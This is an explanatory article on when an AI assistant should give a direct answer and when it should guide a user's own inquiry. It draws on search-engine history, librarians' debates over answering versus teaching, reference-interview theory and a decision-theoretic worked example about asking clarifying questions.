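# When an AI should answer directly and when it should help a user investigate

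## What direct answers and guided investigation are

An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Many assistants can also search the web. An assistant can answer a question directly or guide the person's investigation. A direct answer states a conclusion, so the person doesn't need to consult anything else. A direct answer that combines several sources into one text is called a synthesized answer. In guided investigation, the assistant helps with the person's own inquiry by supplying questions, sources and steps, and the person reaches the conclusion. Reference librarians debated much the same choice before search engines existed.

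A person who asks a question has an information need, meaning whatever they would have to learn to achieve their purpose. The question they ask can differ from the one that would meet this need. Kilian (2025), in *Right Answers to Wrong Questions*, describes how misconceptions lead people to make requests that seem reasonable but cannot help with their task. Even a correct answer to such a request is no use to them, and an assistant often has only the words of the request to go on.

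### The forms a response can take

Direct answers and guided investigation are the two ends of a range of responses. Google's *MUM*, a 2021 announcement of a language model for its search engine, gives the example of a hiker who has climbed Mt. Adams in Washington State, wants to climb Mt. Fuji next fall, and asks what to do differently to prepare. An assistant could respond in at least six ways, which cover most of the range.

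| Form | What the hiker gets | What the hiker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Pack a waterproof jacket and train as you did for Adams." | Follow the advice or ignore it |
| Answer with sources | The same advice, with links to climate records and a trail guide | Open the links, if the advice seems doubtful |
| Several options compared | Two or three ways to prepare, with the cost and risk of each | Choose one |
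| Clarifying question first | "Which month are you going, and what was the weather like on Adams?" | Reply, then deal with whatever form comes next |
| Structured inquiry without a verdict | A list of matters to settle (weather, trails, gear, fitness), with places to look and things to watch for | Look into each and decide |
| Pointer to sources | Links to a trail guide, a weather service and other climbers' reports | Everything else |

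The hiker works out more of the conclusion in each successive row of the table. The exception is the clarifying question, which can lead to anything from a bare answer that fits the hiker better to a long joint inquiry.

The amount of help follows a different order. A good structured inquiry may take more skill to produce than a bare answer, while a list of links takes very little and gives no guidance. An experiment that compares answers with a page of links is comparing the top of the table with the last row, so whatever its result, it doesn't show how people would have done with a good structured inquiry.

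### Lookup, learn and investigate

Whether a direct answer or guided investigation suits a request depends partly on the kind of search it involves. The usual classification, from the information scientist Gary Marchionini's *Exploratory Search* (2006), distinguishes three activities called lookup, learn and investigate.

Lookup returns a discrete item such as a number, a name, a short statement or a particular file. Marchionini compared it to a journalist's questions of who, when and where, rather than what, how and why. Learning searches take several rounds and return material the searcher has to read, compare and interpret. Investigative searches can take a very long time and draw on substantial knowledge the searcher already has. People use them to analyze, evaluate and plan, and sometimes to establish that nobody knows the answer. Learning and investigative searches together make up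 exploratory search, in which people are typically unfamiliar with the field or unsure how to reach their goal.

"How tall is Mt. Fuji?" is a lookup. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) compares it with the hiker's question and points out that "let me google that for you", a sarcastic reply to people who ask what they could easily find, would fit the first question but make no sense for the second. Answering the hiker's question requires comparing two mountains, which Marchionini classifies as learning, to help with a plan, which he classifies as investigation.

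Marchionini stressed that the three kinds overlap, and lookups are often part of larger searches. Google's list of the searches that the hiker in the Mt. Fuji example would have needed in 2021 begins with the elevation of each mountain, and Google found that people make eight queries on average for complex tasks like this. Someone who asks "How tall is Mt. Fuji?" might need only the elevation, perhaps for a quiz, or might be making one of several queries for a larger task, and the responder can't tell which from the wording.

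A yes-or-no question can also seem like a simple lookup when it needs investigation. Google imagined the hiker uploading a photo of a pair of boots, asking whether they would do for Mt. Fuji, and being told they would be fine. A sound answer depends on the season, the route and the condition of the soles, and a photo won't show all of these.

Marchionini concluded that a turn-taking design, in which the person asks and the system returns a result, suits lookup, but that learning and investigating need the person's participation throughout. *Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar conclusion from researchers at a 2019 seminar. They found that dialogue with a search system becomes more useful as a task grows more exploratory and complex, and that simple needs may not be the best use for it.

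Marchionini's lesson rests on two reasons. The first was that a search engine in 2006 could not compare two mountains or draft a training plan, so people had to do it. As late as 2021, Google wrote that the hiker's question "would stump search engines today". This reason no longer holds, because an AI assistant can now produce the comparison and the plan in a single reply. The second is that a learning search is supposed to change what someone knows and can judge, and someone can read a comparison in a reply without having done the comparing. How much that matters is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a hiker and a medical student.

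### From ranked links to AI summaries

Shah and Bender recount that before the 1980s, people often went to a librarian, who interviewed them briefly and then connected them with relevant material. Web search engines let novices skip the interview and type a few keywords instead. The engine returned a ranked list of links, traditionally ten, and the reader looked for the answer in the linked documents.

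Search engines later began to put answers on the results page itself. In *Addressing People's Information Needs Directly in a Web Search Result Page*, Chilton and Teevan studied a week of Microsoft Bing records from August 2010, covering more than 200 million queries from 8 million users. By then, searching for "weather" brought up a forecast where the first result had once been a link to a weather site. Bing also directly displayed exchange rates, flight times and dictionary definitions, among other things. Of the 15 types of answer in the study, phone listings and news accounted for 89% of the volume.

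Most of these were lookups, but the engine could still return something other than what people wanted. Someone who typed "miss usa" got headlines but might have wanted an application form for the pageant, and someone who typed "weather" might have wanted to know what causes it. The new answers also complicated how engineers measured success. They had usually taken a results page without a click as a sign of failure, but now it could mean that the user had found the answer on the page.

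Search engines later began answering fuller questions with a passage from a web page, shown above the links. Next came AI summaries, which are fully synthesized answers. Google's AI Overviews appear with the search results, while its AI Mode works more like a conversation. Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had recently joined the two into one search experience. Each stage moved some work from the reader to the engine. Ranking helped people choose a page, extracted passages saved them from reading it, and summaries now combine several pages for them.

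### The dilemma of the direct answer

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) describes a problem: users appear to prefer direct answers, but the drawbacks for both users and search engine developers are greater than they first seem. In a talk included in Anand and colleagues' seminar report, Potthast contrasted the speed and convenience of direct answers with their errors and a "reduced hypothesis space", meaning that the person considers fewer possible answers.

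If someone searches for what can cause a rash, a page of links might have titles that mention allergies, an infection and a reaction to a new medicine. A single answer that names only allergies may be accurate, but a reader who has just changed medicines may never think of the medicine as a possible cause. It is hard for users to judge whether the time saved is worth what the answer leaves out, because they can't see what is missing.

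In a laboratory study, *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) had 30 people look for answers to 20 questions from real searches. One group saw ten links. Another saw the same links below a single answer, which was useful for half of the questions and useless for the rest. The useless answers were on topic but did not answer the question. For a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, two American health insurance programs, the useless answer warned that officials do not telephone people to ask for financial details.

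Answers raised satisfaction and reduced effort. With ten links alone, people opened an average of 2.4 results per question and spent 85 seconds reading them. A useful answer reduced this to 1.6 results and 55 seconds, and sessions in which people opened nothing rose from 2 in 120 to 17 in 120. People may have read less because the answer had already given them what they needed. But useless answers also reduced reading, to 1.8 results and 60 seconds, which is more troubling because those answers hadn't helped people with the question.

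A third group could browse five answers in a row above the links. When the first answer was useful, this group opened the fewest results, 1.3 on average. Showing more answers evidently did not lead people to the sources, though they may have got some variety from the answers.

Only six people were in the group that saw links alone, so the reading habits of one or two of them could have shifted the baseline considerably. Outside the laboratory, Lieb (2025) similarly found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. That analysis was observational, and the searches that bring up a summary may differ from the others to begin with.

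The dilemma is more serious for some requests than for others. A user who asks for the height of Mt. Fuji doesn't need to see alternatives, and the only risk is a wrong number. The hiker's question about how to prepare is different because it calls for investigative searching. According to Marchionini, this kind of searching emphasizes recall (finding as much of the relevant material as possible) over precision (keeping irrelevant material out), whereas a single answer favors precision about as strongly as a system can.

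The 2020 paper also predates today's assistants, and the direct answers it discusses were extracts from a single source. A synthesized answer could name all three causes of the rash in one sentence, giving the reader more possibilities than a hurried look at some links would. It could also blend conflicting sources into one smooth paragraph, so the reader would not learn that they disagree. Shah and Bender are more pessimistic, and think that reducing people's interaction with a search system can harm much more than the accuracy of what they find.

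People may not want guided investigation. Marchionini noted that search systems return better results when people mark which of the first results were relevant, but that people are often unwilling to do even that. Guided investigation requires several rounds of thought, so it has to overcome the same reluctance.

### How many people use assistants and AI summaries

Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Pichai reported that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July. Google said AI Overviews exceeded 2.5 billion monthly users in June (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). These are company counts of users, and they do not show how many people read the responses or relied on them.

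About half of US adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), an account of a Pew Research Center report. It says 42% of chatbot users search for information with one. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026), which draws on the same report, gives the figure as four in ten of all adults, which would be about twice as many people.

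Far more people come across synthesized answers without looking for them, because search engines show them AI summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 77% of US adults said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% the year before, though Eddy notes that people may be noticing them more. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% said they ever read the summaries and 30% said they did not.

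### The course of a request

A person makes a request for a purpose, which their words may express well or poorly. The assistant can take the words as they stand or ask about the purpose. It then gathers material and decides whether to give one conclusion or show the sources and disagreements from which the person could draw their own. The person reads the reply, may learn something from it, and either checks it or accepts it without checking.

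Some effects come later, if the same person faces a similar task without the assistant and has to rely on what they learned from earlier ones. Some users are also responsible for noticing when an AI system has made a mistake or misbehaved, and they need enough knowledge and practice to judge its work. The companies that build the assistants influence each of these steps in advance through how they train a model and instruct it on when to answer and when to ask.

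## How librarians argued over answering and teaching

For more than a century, reference librarians disagreed over whether to give people answers or teach them to find answers themselves, a dispute they called the "information versus instruction" debate. Most libraries did some of both, so the dispute was about what a librarian owes someone who has just asked a question.

### The first arguments for self-reliance

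In *Reference Service*, a 1960 talk, Rothstein recalled that less than a century earlier American libraries took no responsibility for helping readers, though individual librarians often did so as a courtesy. In 1876 Samuel Green of the Worcester Public Library in Massachusetts proposed that librarians should talk with readers and assist them. He thought many people would need encouragement to ask, so he recommended a "hearty reception", as Genz recounts in *Working the Reference Desk*. In 1887 a committee suggested that the Boston Public Library employ someone solely to answer questions and direct inquirers, but the trustees replied that this was hardly practicable because it would take staff away from other work.

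College librarians were more concerned with what students would be able to do later. Holley, in *Academic Libraries in 1876*, quotes Otis Robinson of the University of Rochester, who wrote that a college accomplishes a great deal if it can "send students out self-reliant in their investigations". Two years later Justin Winsor of Harvard preferred to refer students to a book instead of answering directly, so that they would get into the habit of using reference books. According to Wynar's *Reference Theory*, John Cotton Dana was arguing by 1911 that instruction was the librarian's chief duty.

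In 1915 William Warner Bishop gave a different reason for not answering. He argued that librarians could never know enough about every subject to give scholars expert help, so they should concentrate on library methods. This argument is weaker now that librarians can use AI. *From Learning Tool to Teaching Partner* (2025) describes librarians who use generative AI to learn the basics and vocabulary of subjects outside their expertise. An AI assistant also covers far more subjects than any librarian, though it can make mistakes in all of them.

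### Three theories of how much to help

In a 1930 textbook, James Wyer divided theories of reference service into conservative, moderate and liberal. Under the conservative theory, a library should organize its material well and teach people to help themselves. Wyer put Dana and Bishop in this group. Under the moderate theory, librarians could do more than instruct, and he thought many libraries had already reached this stage. Wyer favored the liberal theory, under which a library should find ways "to satisfy every questioner".

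Rothstein renamed these theories minimum, middling and maximum, and set out the basis for each. The minimum theory rested partly on the educational premise that librarians serve inexperienced readers best by showing them how to look, while experienced readers rarely need help. It also rested on fears that the library would never have enough staff, that patrons would make exorbitant demands, and that librarians would get things wrong. Rothstein called this last fear "errorophobia".

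The maximum theory rested partly on efficiency. Its supporters argued that having information matters more to a legislator, a businessman or a researcher than learning how to get it, so a librarian should do the search whenever the time it saves the client is worth more than the time it takes the librarian. The theory also rested on faith that a trained librarian could search at least as well as the client, and could even check that the results were valid.

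Rothstein thought that libraries in the middle were inconsistent. A visitor who wanted Babe Ruth's home run record would probably have to look it up in a sports encyclopedia, while someone who telephoned the same department would be told the answer. University librarians watched for students who pretended to know less than they did to get their assignments done for them, but they would trace a quotation or even compile a bibliography for a professor.

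Rothstein's efficiency test gives a different result when an AI answers. An AI's time costs very little, so the time it saves the client will nearly always be worth more. By that test, it should answer almost everyone directly, and even do a student's homework. Rothstein avoided that conclusion by exempting students. Rothstein thought other patrons had no more reason to learn search techniques than to learn how to fix a carburetor. The exemption protects learning only if whoever answers can tell who is a student, and even then it leaves out adults who are trying to learn something.

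The case for the minimum theory also looks weaker for an AI assistant, which doesn't run short of staff and can handle demands that would have overwhelmed a reference desk. But the theory's educational premise and its fear of error still apply.

### The case for answering

In a 1965 article, Anita Schiller made one of the best-known arguments against teaching at the reference desk. She argued that finding and providing information is the librarian's professional skill, and that a patron who asks a question is asking the librarian to use it. If the librarian gives a lesson instead, the patron has to do the work. Schiller described such instruction as "offering less service instead of more" (quoted in Eckel, 2007, *Fostering Self-Regulated Learning at the Reference Desk*). She added that mixing answering and teaching leaves patrons unsure what kind of help the library offers.

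Schiller gave two reasons why librarians taught anyway, according to *Cyberspace or Face-to-Face* (Desai and Graves, 2008). Some libraries didn't have the staff to answer everyone, and many librarians believed that libraries existed for people's self-improvement. Schiller thought it presumptuous to make patrons sit through a lesson for the sake of self-improvement. She had a point about staffing. In *Bibliographic Instruction*, Harris's 1992 survey of Canadian librarians, one respondent wrote that instruction at their institution aimed mainly to make patrons self-sufficient, because the reference desk had so few staff.

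Bill Katz, who wrote a standard reference textbook, argued in its 1997 edition that a librarian could consistently teach or consistently solve the individual's problem, but not both. In 2001 he claimed that at least 95% of library users do not want to find information for themselves. Pauline Wilson had gone further in 1979 and denied that librarians were teachers, calling the idea an "organization fiction" that the profession quietly accepted.

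These arguments are much stronger if the answers are right, and often they weren't. Researchers had people pose as patrons and ask librarians simple factual questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Gremmels and Lehmann report in *Assessment of Student Learning from Reference Service* that staff in such studies generally answered 50–60% of the questions correctly. In 2002 John Richardson objected that the questions were unlike those real patrons ask. In his own study of a representative sample, librarians were accurate 90% of the time when they recommended a source or a strategy. The two results measure different things, but they are consistent with librarians being more reliable at recommending sources than at supplying facts.

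Schiller had changed her view by 1982 because libraries had become more complex and had added new reference tools. Desai and Graves add that searching an electronic database is hard to separate from finding the answer, since people have to look at the first results and refine the search. That was a good reason to teach searching in 2008, but it is less convincing now that an assistant can refine the search by itself.

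### The case for teaching

The strongest arguments for teaching at the desk are more about the student's question than the search for an answer. Elmborg (2002), in *Teaching at the Desk*, compared a reference exchange to a conference between a writing teacher and a student. The teacher can help the student see what they are trying to argue, but shouldn't write the essay. Elmborg argued that a librarian who answers without explaining how or why is likewise "taking the question away from the student". The student then depends on the librarian the next time too.

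This argument relies on the premise that students often come to the desk before they know their question, and that working it out is part of the assignment. The argument has little force for someone who wants a phone number. It applies to a student who asks for "something on the causes of the First World War", because choosing which causes to write about is much of what the student has to learn.

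Eckel developed the idea by comparing the librarian to a tutor. A tutor lets the student do the work but keeps them on a promising path, points out common errors and confirms when they have succeeded. Eckel wanted librarians to do the same when students searched. At first the librarian would help the student judge how the search was going, and the student would gradually take over that judgment.

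Eckel also borrowed the librarian James Rettig's term "judgment junctures" for the points at which only the user can decide, such as whether a source is relevant. Rettig thought a librarian should bring the user to these points as quickly as possible. This suggests a division of labor that both sides of the debate could accept. The librarian could pick the database and find ten articles on the war, and the student would decide which ones mattered for the essay. An AI assistant could do the librarian's part, and the user would lose little by skipping those steps, unless the purpose was to learn them.

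Eckel acknowledged that tutoring won't suit every exchange, because a tutor can't do much for someone who doesn't care about the question. Students do much of their research because a course requires it, they are conscious of time, and they often settle for the first results they find.

### Nielsen's argument about distribution

Schiller and Elmborg were both concerned with the person at the reference desk. In the 1982 article *Teacher or Intermediary*, Nielsen, who ran the reference department at Northwestern University Library, was more concerned with the people who never came to the desk.

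Nielsen observed that almost everyone who enters a library has a question a librarian could answer, but most people don't ask. Librarians can give full, digested answers to the minority who do, but they wouldn't have time if everyone asked. When libraries began to offer online searches, Nielsen saw them limit demand in other ways, by charging fees, publicizing the service very little, and giving the impression that it was only for advanced researchers.

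Teaching spreads the benefit more widely, because people who have learned to search can answer their own questions. Nielsen also observed that teaching programs brought more questions to the desk, and more interesting ones. In a later study that Desai and Graves cite, Stewart Saunders put the increase at two to seven questions for each person taught.

Nielsen suspected that answering appealed to librarians more than it should have because of its status. A librarian who answers questions resembles a doctor, and doctors have higher status than teachers. But he also called much of what librarians taught "mind-deadening". He wanted a new role based on sharing knowledge, and admitted that nobody had fully worked one out.

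The part of the distribution argument that depends on scarce time fails for AI. Rothstein had once heard that the New York Public Library expected each librarian in its Information Division to handle 50 to 60 inquiries an hour, whereas an AI system can answer an enormous number of people at once. People who would be too embarrassed to approach a desk can type their question in private, which partly solves the problem Green saw in 1876. Companies still limit access to their best models by price, so answers aren't equally available to everyone. This inequality is a reason to lower prices, but only a weak reason to teach users.

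Some of Nielsen's concern still applies when help isn't scarce. People with access to the same assistant can get very different amounts of help from it. Desai and Graves cite Melissa Gross's argument that the least competent searchers are also the least likely to realize they need guidance. If so, unlimited answers will be most useful to people who already know what to ask, and spreading the benefit would still require some teaching.

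Nielsen also believed that dependence on librarians, though convenient, was against users' long-term interests. The claim applies no matter how busy librarians are. Busy librarians and a desk that closed at night limited this dependence, because people had to manage many of their questions alone, but an assistant that is always available removes that limit.

### What patrons wanted and what they learned

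Surveys mostly found that patrons liked being taught, although Katz's figure of 95% implies that they would resent it. In 1976 Benita Howell, Edward Reeves and John Van Willigen reported that patrons were more satisfied with reference service when it included some instruction. In 1987 Gillian Michell and Roma Harris asked librarians and patrons to rate the quality of reference exchanges. They called the teaching element "inclusion" because the librarian includes the patron in the process. Male patrons and librarians of both sexes gave higher ratings to exchanges with high inclusion. Eckel, who summarizes both studies, does not list female patrons among those who did, so the preference may not have been universal. Higher ratings also do not mean that people learned more.

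For Desai and Graves's study, observers recorded 567 exchanges at one university library's information desk over about five weeks in spring 2006. In 52% of them, instruction wasn't possible, for example because someone needed help with a paper jam. Of the other 273, 89% included instruction.

The researchers also collected 88 survey forms from patrons. On these, 57% said they definitely wanted the librarian to teach them how to find the information, and another 27% said it would be nice. Only 6% wanted the librarian to simply find it for them, far below Katz's 95%. However, only 16% of patrons returned the form, and those who had enjoyed the lesson may have been more willing to fill it in. The observers' record of what people asked for is less helpful, because they counted "Can you help me find..." as a request for instruction, when someone who says that may just want the librarian to find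 it.

The same researchers had earlier studied instant messaging and chat, which are closer to how people use an AI assistant. Librarians gave some instruction about as often in these services as at the desk, in 83% of suitable exchanges by instant message and 82% by chat, but the kind of instruction differed. They led patrons step by step in 63% of exchanges at the desk, 42% by instant message and 25% by chat. They explained research terms and concepts in 17% at the desk, but only 5% by instant message and 3% by chat. Desai and Graves suggest that typing long explanations was impractical. An AI assistant can easily write long explanations, though people may not want to read them.

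Of the patrons surveyed at the desk, 88% said they had learned something about how to find what they were looking for. Gremmels and Lehmann tested such reports at Wartburg, a small college in Iowa, by having students describe what a librarian had just taught them and having the librarian separately record what they had meant to teach. They collected 143 student forms in spring 2003 and 121 in the following academic year, covering only questions that the librarian considered instructional.

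Almost all the students, 94% in the first round and 98% in the second, said the librarian had taught them something. But in the first round, only 60% of their descriptions matched what the librarian had meant to teach. Another 20% were unrelated, and the other 20% were too vague to judge. In one mismatch, the librarian had taught two business databases, and the student described getting information about companies from websites that the college recommended. Students were best at identifying lessons about a particular tool, and some may have learned skills that they couldn't put into words.

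The gap between 94% and 60% is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports that they have learned something. A match doesn't prove learning either, since a student can name a database without being able to use it. Neither study tested whether patrons could search better by themselves afterward, which matters most to the case for teaching. The Wartburg librarians concluded that an exchange at a desk might be too short for teaching, and began moving instructional questions to appointments of up to 30 minutes. Early results suggested that students then learned more of what the librarians intended.

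### Letting the patron choose

The debate partly settled on the view that a librarian may teach at the desk if the patron can choose something else. Eckel attributes this view to Rettig, to James Rice, and even to Katz in the 2002 edition of the textbook. Rettig wrote that a patron might want the information itself, instruction in using a source, or just the source. Eckel recommended watching for cues and asking patrons directly whether they wanted in-depth help. Herbert White complained that courses for librarians concentrated on reference tools and included little on how clients' needs differ.

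Letting people choose between an answer and a lesson meets much of Schiller's objection, because a lesson they can decline is an extra service. It does less to meet Elmborg's concern, because a student who chooses the answer still doesn't work through the question themselves. If Gross is right, the people who most need a lesson are also the least likely to choose one.

Not all librarians had accepted the settlement. Harris surveyed 91 academic librarians, 120 public librarians and 77 special librarians, who mostly work for companies and other organizations. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

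| Statement | Academic | Public | Special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians should offer instruction only when users request it | 1.79 | 2.76 | 3.52 |
| Librarians should avoid spoon-feeding information to users | 4.56 | 4.02 | 3.22 |
| The main goal is to help users become independent | 5.59 | 4.37 | 3.61 |
| Teaching is as important as providing information | 6.02 | 4.15 | 3.76 |

On average, all three groups disagreed that librarians should teach only when asked, and academic librarians disagreed strongly. A librarian can offer a lesson without being asked and still accept a refusal, but some respondents were less willing to accept one. One public librarian advised colleagues to "try hard to sneak it in!" At the desk that Desai and Graves observed, 79% of patrons who hadn't asked for instruction got it anyway.

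More recent research casts doubt on whether librarians think in terms of these two sides. Patterson (2022) reviews a study in which Amy VanScoy asked 66 librarians in Slovenia, South Africa and the United States to sort 35 statements by how well each matched their own thinking. The answers of 53 librarians fell into three patterns. One centered on empathy and transformation, the second on communication and providing information, and the third on empowerment and learning. A user's interests were central to all three.

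### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The librarians' arguments about the person asking also apply to AI assistants. A student can miss the chance to work out an answer whether a machine or a librarian supplies it, and a busy executive has little use for a lesson from either. Eckel reports that Constance Miller and Rettig argued in 1985 that librarians should keep users dependent on them to avoid becoming obsolete. Companies that sell AI assistants have a similar interest, since they benefit when people keep coming back.

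Librarians mostly taught people to use catalogs, indexes and databases, however, and an assistant can now do much of that work. Rothstein's comparison with the carburetor is more persuasive now for those skills. It is much less persuasive for deciding what to ask and whether to believe the result, which Elmborg and Eckel wanted to protect.

A librarian's answer also usually came from a source that the patron could see. The university librarians in Rothstein's talk would find a fact in a reference book, but they avoided summarizing or interpreting data and left responsibility for its validity with the book's author and publisher. An assistant's synthesized answer is a new text that the publishers of its sources haven't approved, and sometimes it gives no source. Users therefore have to trust an assistant with the interpretation and validation that only Rothstein's most ambitious librarians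 would take on.

Librarians are also accountable in ways that an assistant is not. A patron can go back to the person who gave a wrong answer, and colleagues may overhear the mistake. Rothstein mocked errorophobia, but it gave librarians a reason to rely on their sources and to admit when they couldn't answer a question. In the exchanges Desai and Graves observed, librarians consulted one another 29 times and referred patrons to a different librarian in another 33 cases. A company is responsible for its assistant, but usually nobody there reads an answer before the user gets it.

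The largest difference between a librarian and an AI assistant may be how much each knows about the person asking. Librarians at the desk never had to settle much of the debate, because different people went to different libraries. A corporate librarian could assume that patrons wanted results, and a college librarian that they were there to learn. The Wartburg librarians also taught in the college's courses, so they could remind a student of what an earlier class had covered. Librarians could also see how people reacted. Desai and Graves found that 94% of patrons who looked interested in learning received instruction, compared with 73% of those who didn't. An AI assistant gets requests from executives and first-year students through the same text box, often in the same words. Unless it remembers something useful from earlier conversations, it has to ask or guess which kind of person it is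 helping.

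## Asking what the user needs before answering

An assistant that can't tell who is asking can start by asking what the user needs. Librarians call this kind of conversation a reference interview. Brown (2008), in *The Reference Interview*, considers a patron who requests "information on breast cancer". The patron could be a biology graduate student who needs current, detailed research, or a high school student who needs something simpler for a paper. A newly diagnosed patient or the sister of a survivor would need a completely different approach.

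### From a vague need to a request

The classic account of the reference interview dates from 1968, when Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped interviews with special librarians and information specialists. Taylor thought the reference interview was one of the most complex acts of human communication, because one person has to describe to another something they don't know. He divided the patron's need into four levels:

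1. The visceral need is real but unexpressed, and may be only a vague dissatisfaction.
2. The conscious need is one the person can describe to themselves, though the description is probably ambiguous and rambling.
3. The formalized need is a concrete statement of what the person is unsure about.
4. The compromised need is the question they finally put to the library, which they have reshaped to fit what they think it can deliver.

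Suppose an engineer has a machine that keeps breaking down. At first they may only feel that something is wrong. Later they might tell a colleague, at some length, that the problem seems to get worse on hot days. The formalized question might be how a certain seal behaves at high temperatures. At the library, though, they ask for a handbook on seals, because they expect a library to have one. The librarian can hand it over in a minute, but it may contain nothing about heat.

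People who don't know the librarian well tend to begin with the compromised question. Taylor's librarians recalled one person who asked for an address and turned out to need a search on molds, and another who asked whether a place existed and turned out to need a search on rat repellents. A skilled librarian works back from the compromised question to the formalized need, and sometimes to the conscious need, before searching.

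Taylor also distinguished commands from questions. In a command, a person asks for a specific item that they have already decided will meet their need. A question describes an area of doubt, and it can change as the person learns more. He thought libraries had built their systems for commands, though many of their users had questions.

An AI assistant removes one reason to compromise, because it accepts a rambling paragraph about a machine and hot days, which a card catalog could not. An engineer who knows this could start with the conscious need. But some people compromise because they have already settled on the wrong solution or are embarrassed by how little they know, and a more flexible system doesn't by itself change either.

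### What a librarian tries to find out

Taylor found that librarians tried to get five kinds of information, which he called filters. The first is the subject. When one client asked about "contact terminals", the librarian drew on experience in radio engineering to suggest spring terminals and then soldered ones, before learning that the client meant a wrapped type.

The second filter, the person's objective, was probably the most important. People often can't define what they want, but they can say why they need it, and the reason can change the whole inquiry. The third filter is their background, including their position and what they already know. This can be hard to learn when the person at the desk was sent by a vice president and doesn't know the reason for the request.

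The fourth filter is how the request relates to the library's files. The librarian has to translate the request into terms the catalogs and indexes use, and any hint from the client can help. One client's vague memory of a volume from about 1963 was enough to start a search.

The last filter is what kind of answer the person will accept. Needing an answer in 30 minutes rules out most kinds, and someone asking outside their own field may prefer a review article to a full search. People may also need help judging what they receive. One librarian estimated that when researchers got conflicting figures, only 1% evaluated the evidence. The rest took the first number on the pile, averaged the numbers, or picked the one that best fit their own. This was one person's impression, but it suggests that even experts may want more than sources alone.

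An AI assistant can handle the fourth filter without asking the user, since it writes its own searches. The other four depend on facts about the user. Taylor had no figures on how often an interview changed a request, and his librarians served motivated, critical clients with substantial problems. When people ask an assistant for a recipe, what they request may differ less often from what they need.

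### Why people can't simply say what they need

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, extended Taylor's idea into a criticism of search systems. They argued that an information need begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which someone faces a problem and realizes that what they know is inadequate for solving it. They generally can't specify what information would fix this, because that is what they don't know.

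Search systems of the time returned the documents that most closely matched the request. Belkin and colleagues objected that there is little reason to expect a close match, because a document is a coherent statement of what its author knows, while a request reflects what the user doesn't know. For example, someone who doesn't suspect that a new medicine caused their rash won't mention the medicine in the query, so the page that would help them most may match it poorly.

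The researchers proposed that people should describe their problem instead of requesting information. They interviewed 35 people and found only two whose needs seemed suitable for ordinary matching, though this was an intuitive judgment from a small sample. They also accepted that people can sometimes specify exactly what they need, such as the height of a mountain.

If users have trouble specifying what information they need, an assistant that asks "What information do you need?" leaves them with the same problem. They can more easily say what has happened and what they are trying to do.

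### How to ask

Librarians distinguish between closed and open questions. A closed question limits the reply to a few choices, as when a librarian in a chat service asked, "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" An open question lets the patron answer in their own words, as in "How are you hoping to use this information?" Both examples come from *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), which presents a scheme for classifying such exchanges. Closed questions are quick to answer, but they only work if the librarian has already thought of the right possibilities.

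In *Neutral questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) recommended asking about the person's situation, the gap they face, and how they expect to use the information. A librarian might ask an engineer what they were doing when the problem came up, what is stopping them now, and what they would do with a good answer. These questions steer the conversation more than a general invitation to say more, without imposing the librarian's guess about the subject.

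Librarians are often advised not to ask "Why do you want this?", even though it seems a simpler way to learn someone's purpose. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, argue that "why" is ambiguous and can provoke unproductive or even hostile replies. A patron might hear it as a demand to justify the request. Dewdney and Michell suggest giving context for the question or using neutral questions instead.

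Some requests don't need an interview. When someone in a chat couldn't find a court form called a Writ of Execution, the librarian just sent the link. Librarians can also ask questions after answering, such as "Does this completely answer your question?" An assistant could do the same to avoid delaying the answer.

### The number of the advice nurse

Shah and Bender give an example in which the answer depends on a detail the user left out. A person in the United States asks, "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" without knowing that the service they can call depends on their hospital or insurance plan. An experienced information specialist may well know this from earlier requests, and would ask about the person's plan.

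A page of search results gives the person some chance to work it out, because the names of different hospitals and insurers appear beside the links. Shah and Bender expected a language model to give a single number, which might be for the wrong plan or even invented. They wrote in 2022 that an artificial agent would need "science-fiction level advances" to substitute for the specialist. Assistants now routinely ask about a person's circumstances, so that view was too pessimistic about their ability to ask. But when an assistant doesn't ask, it may still give a confident answer to an incomplete question.

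The example also shows why telling users to write better requests isn't enough. The caller knows who their insurer is but has no reason to mention it, so they need someone else to know that it matters.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant could ask about the insurer, but it could also list the numbers for several plans and let the caller choose. Decision theory offers a way to compare these options, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to AI assistants. The assistant should ask if:

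*expected value of the best reply after hearing the user's answer − expected value of the best reply now > cost of asking*

The expected value of a reply is its average value across the possible readings of the request, weighted by how likely each reading is. Asking takes the user's time and effort. Suppose 70% of callers have insurer A and 30% have insurer B, and the right number is worth 10 and the wrong one 0.

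| What the assistant does | Value if insurer A (70%) | Value if insurer B (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A's number | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Gives B's number | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Gives both, with labels | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Asks, then gives the right number | 10 | 10 | 10, minus the cost of asking |

If the assistant can give only one number, its best choice without asking is A's, which is worth 7. Asking first raises the value to 10, so it is worthwhile if the burden of asking is below 3. Giving both numbers is worth 8 whichever one the caller needs, slightly less than giving only the right one, because the caller has to find theirs. If the assistant can give both, asking adds only 2, so it is worthwhile only if the burden is below 2.

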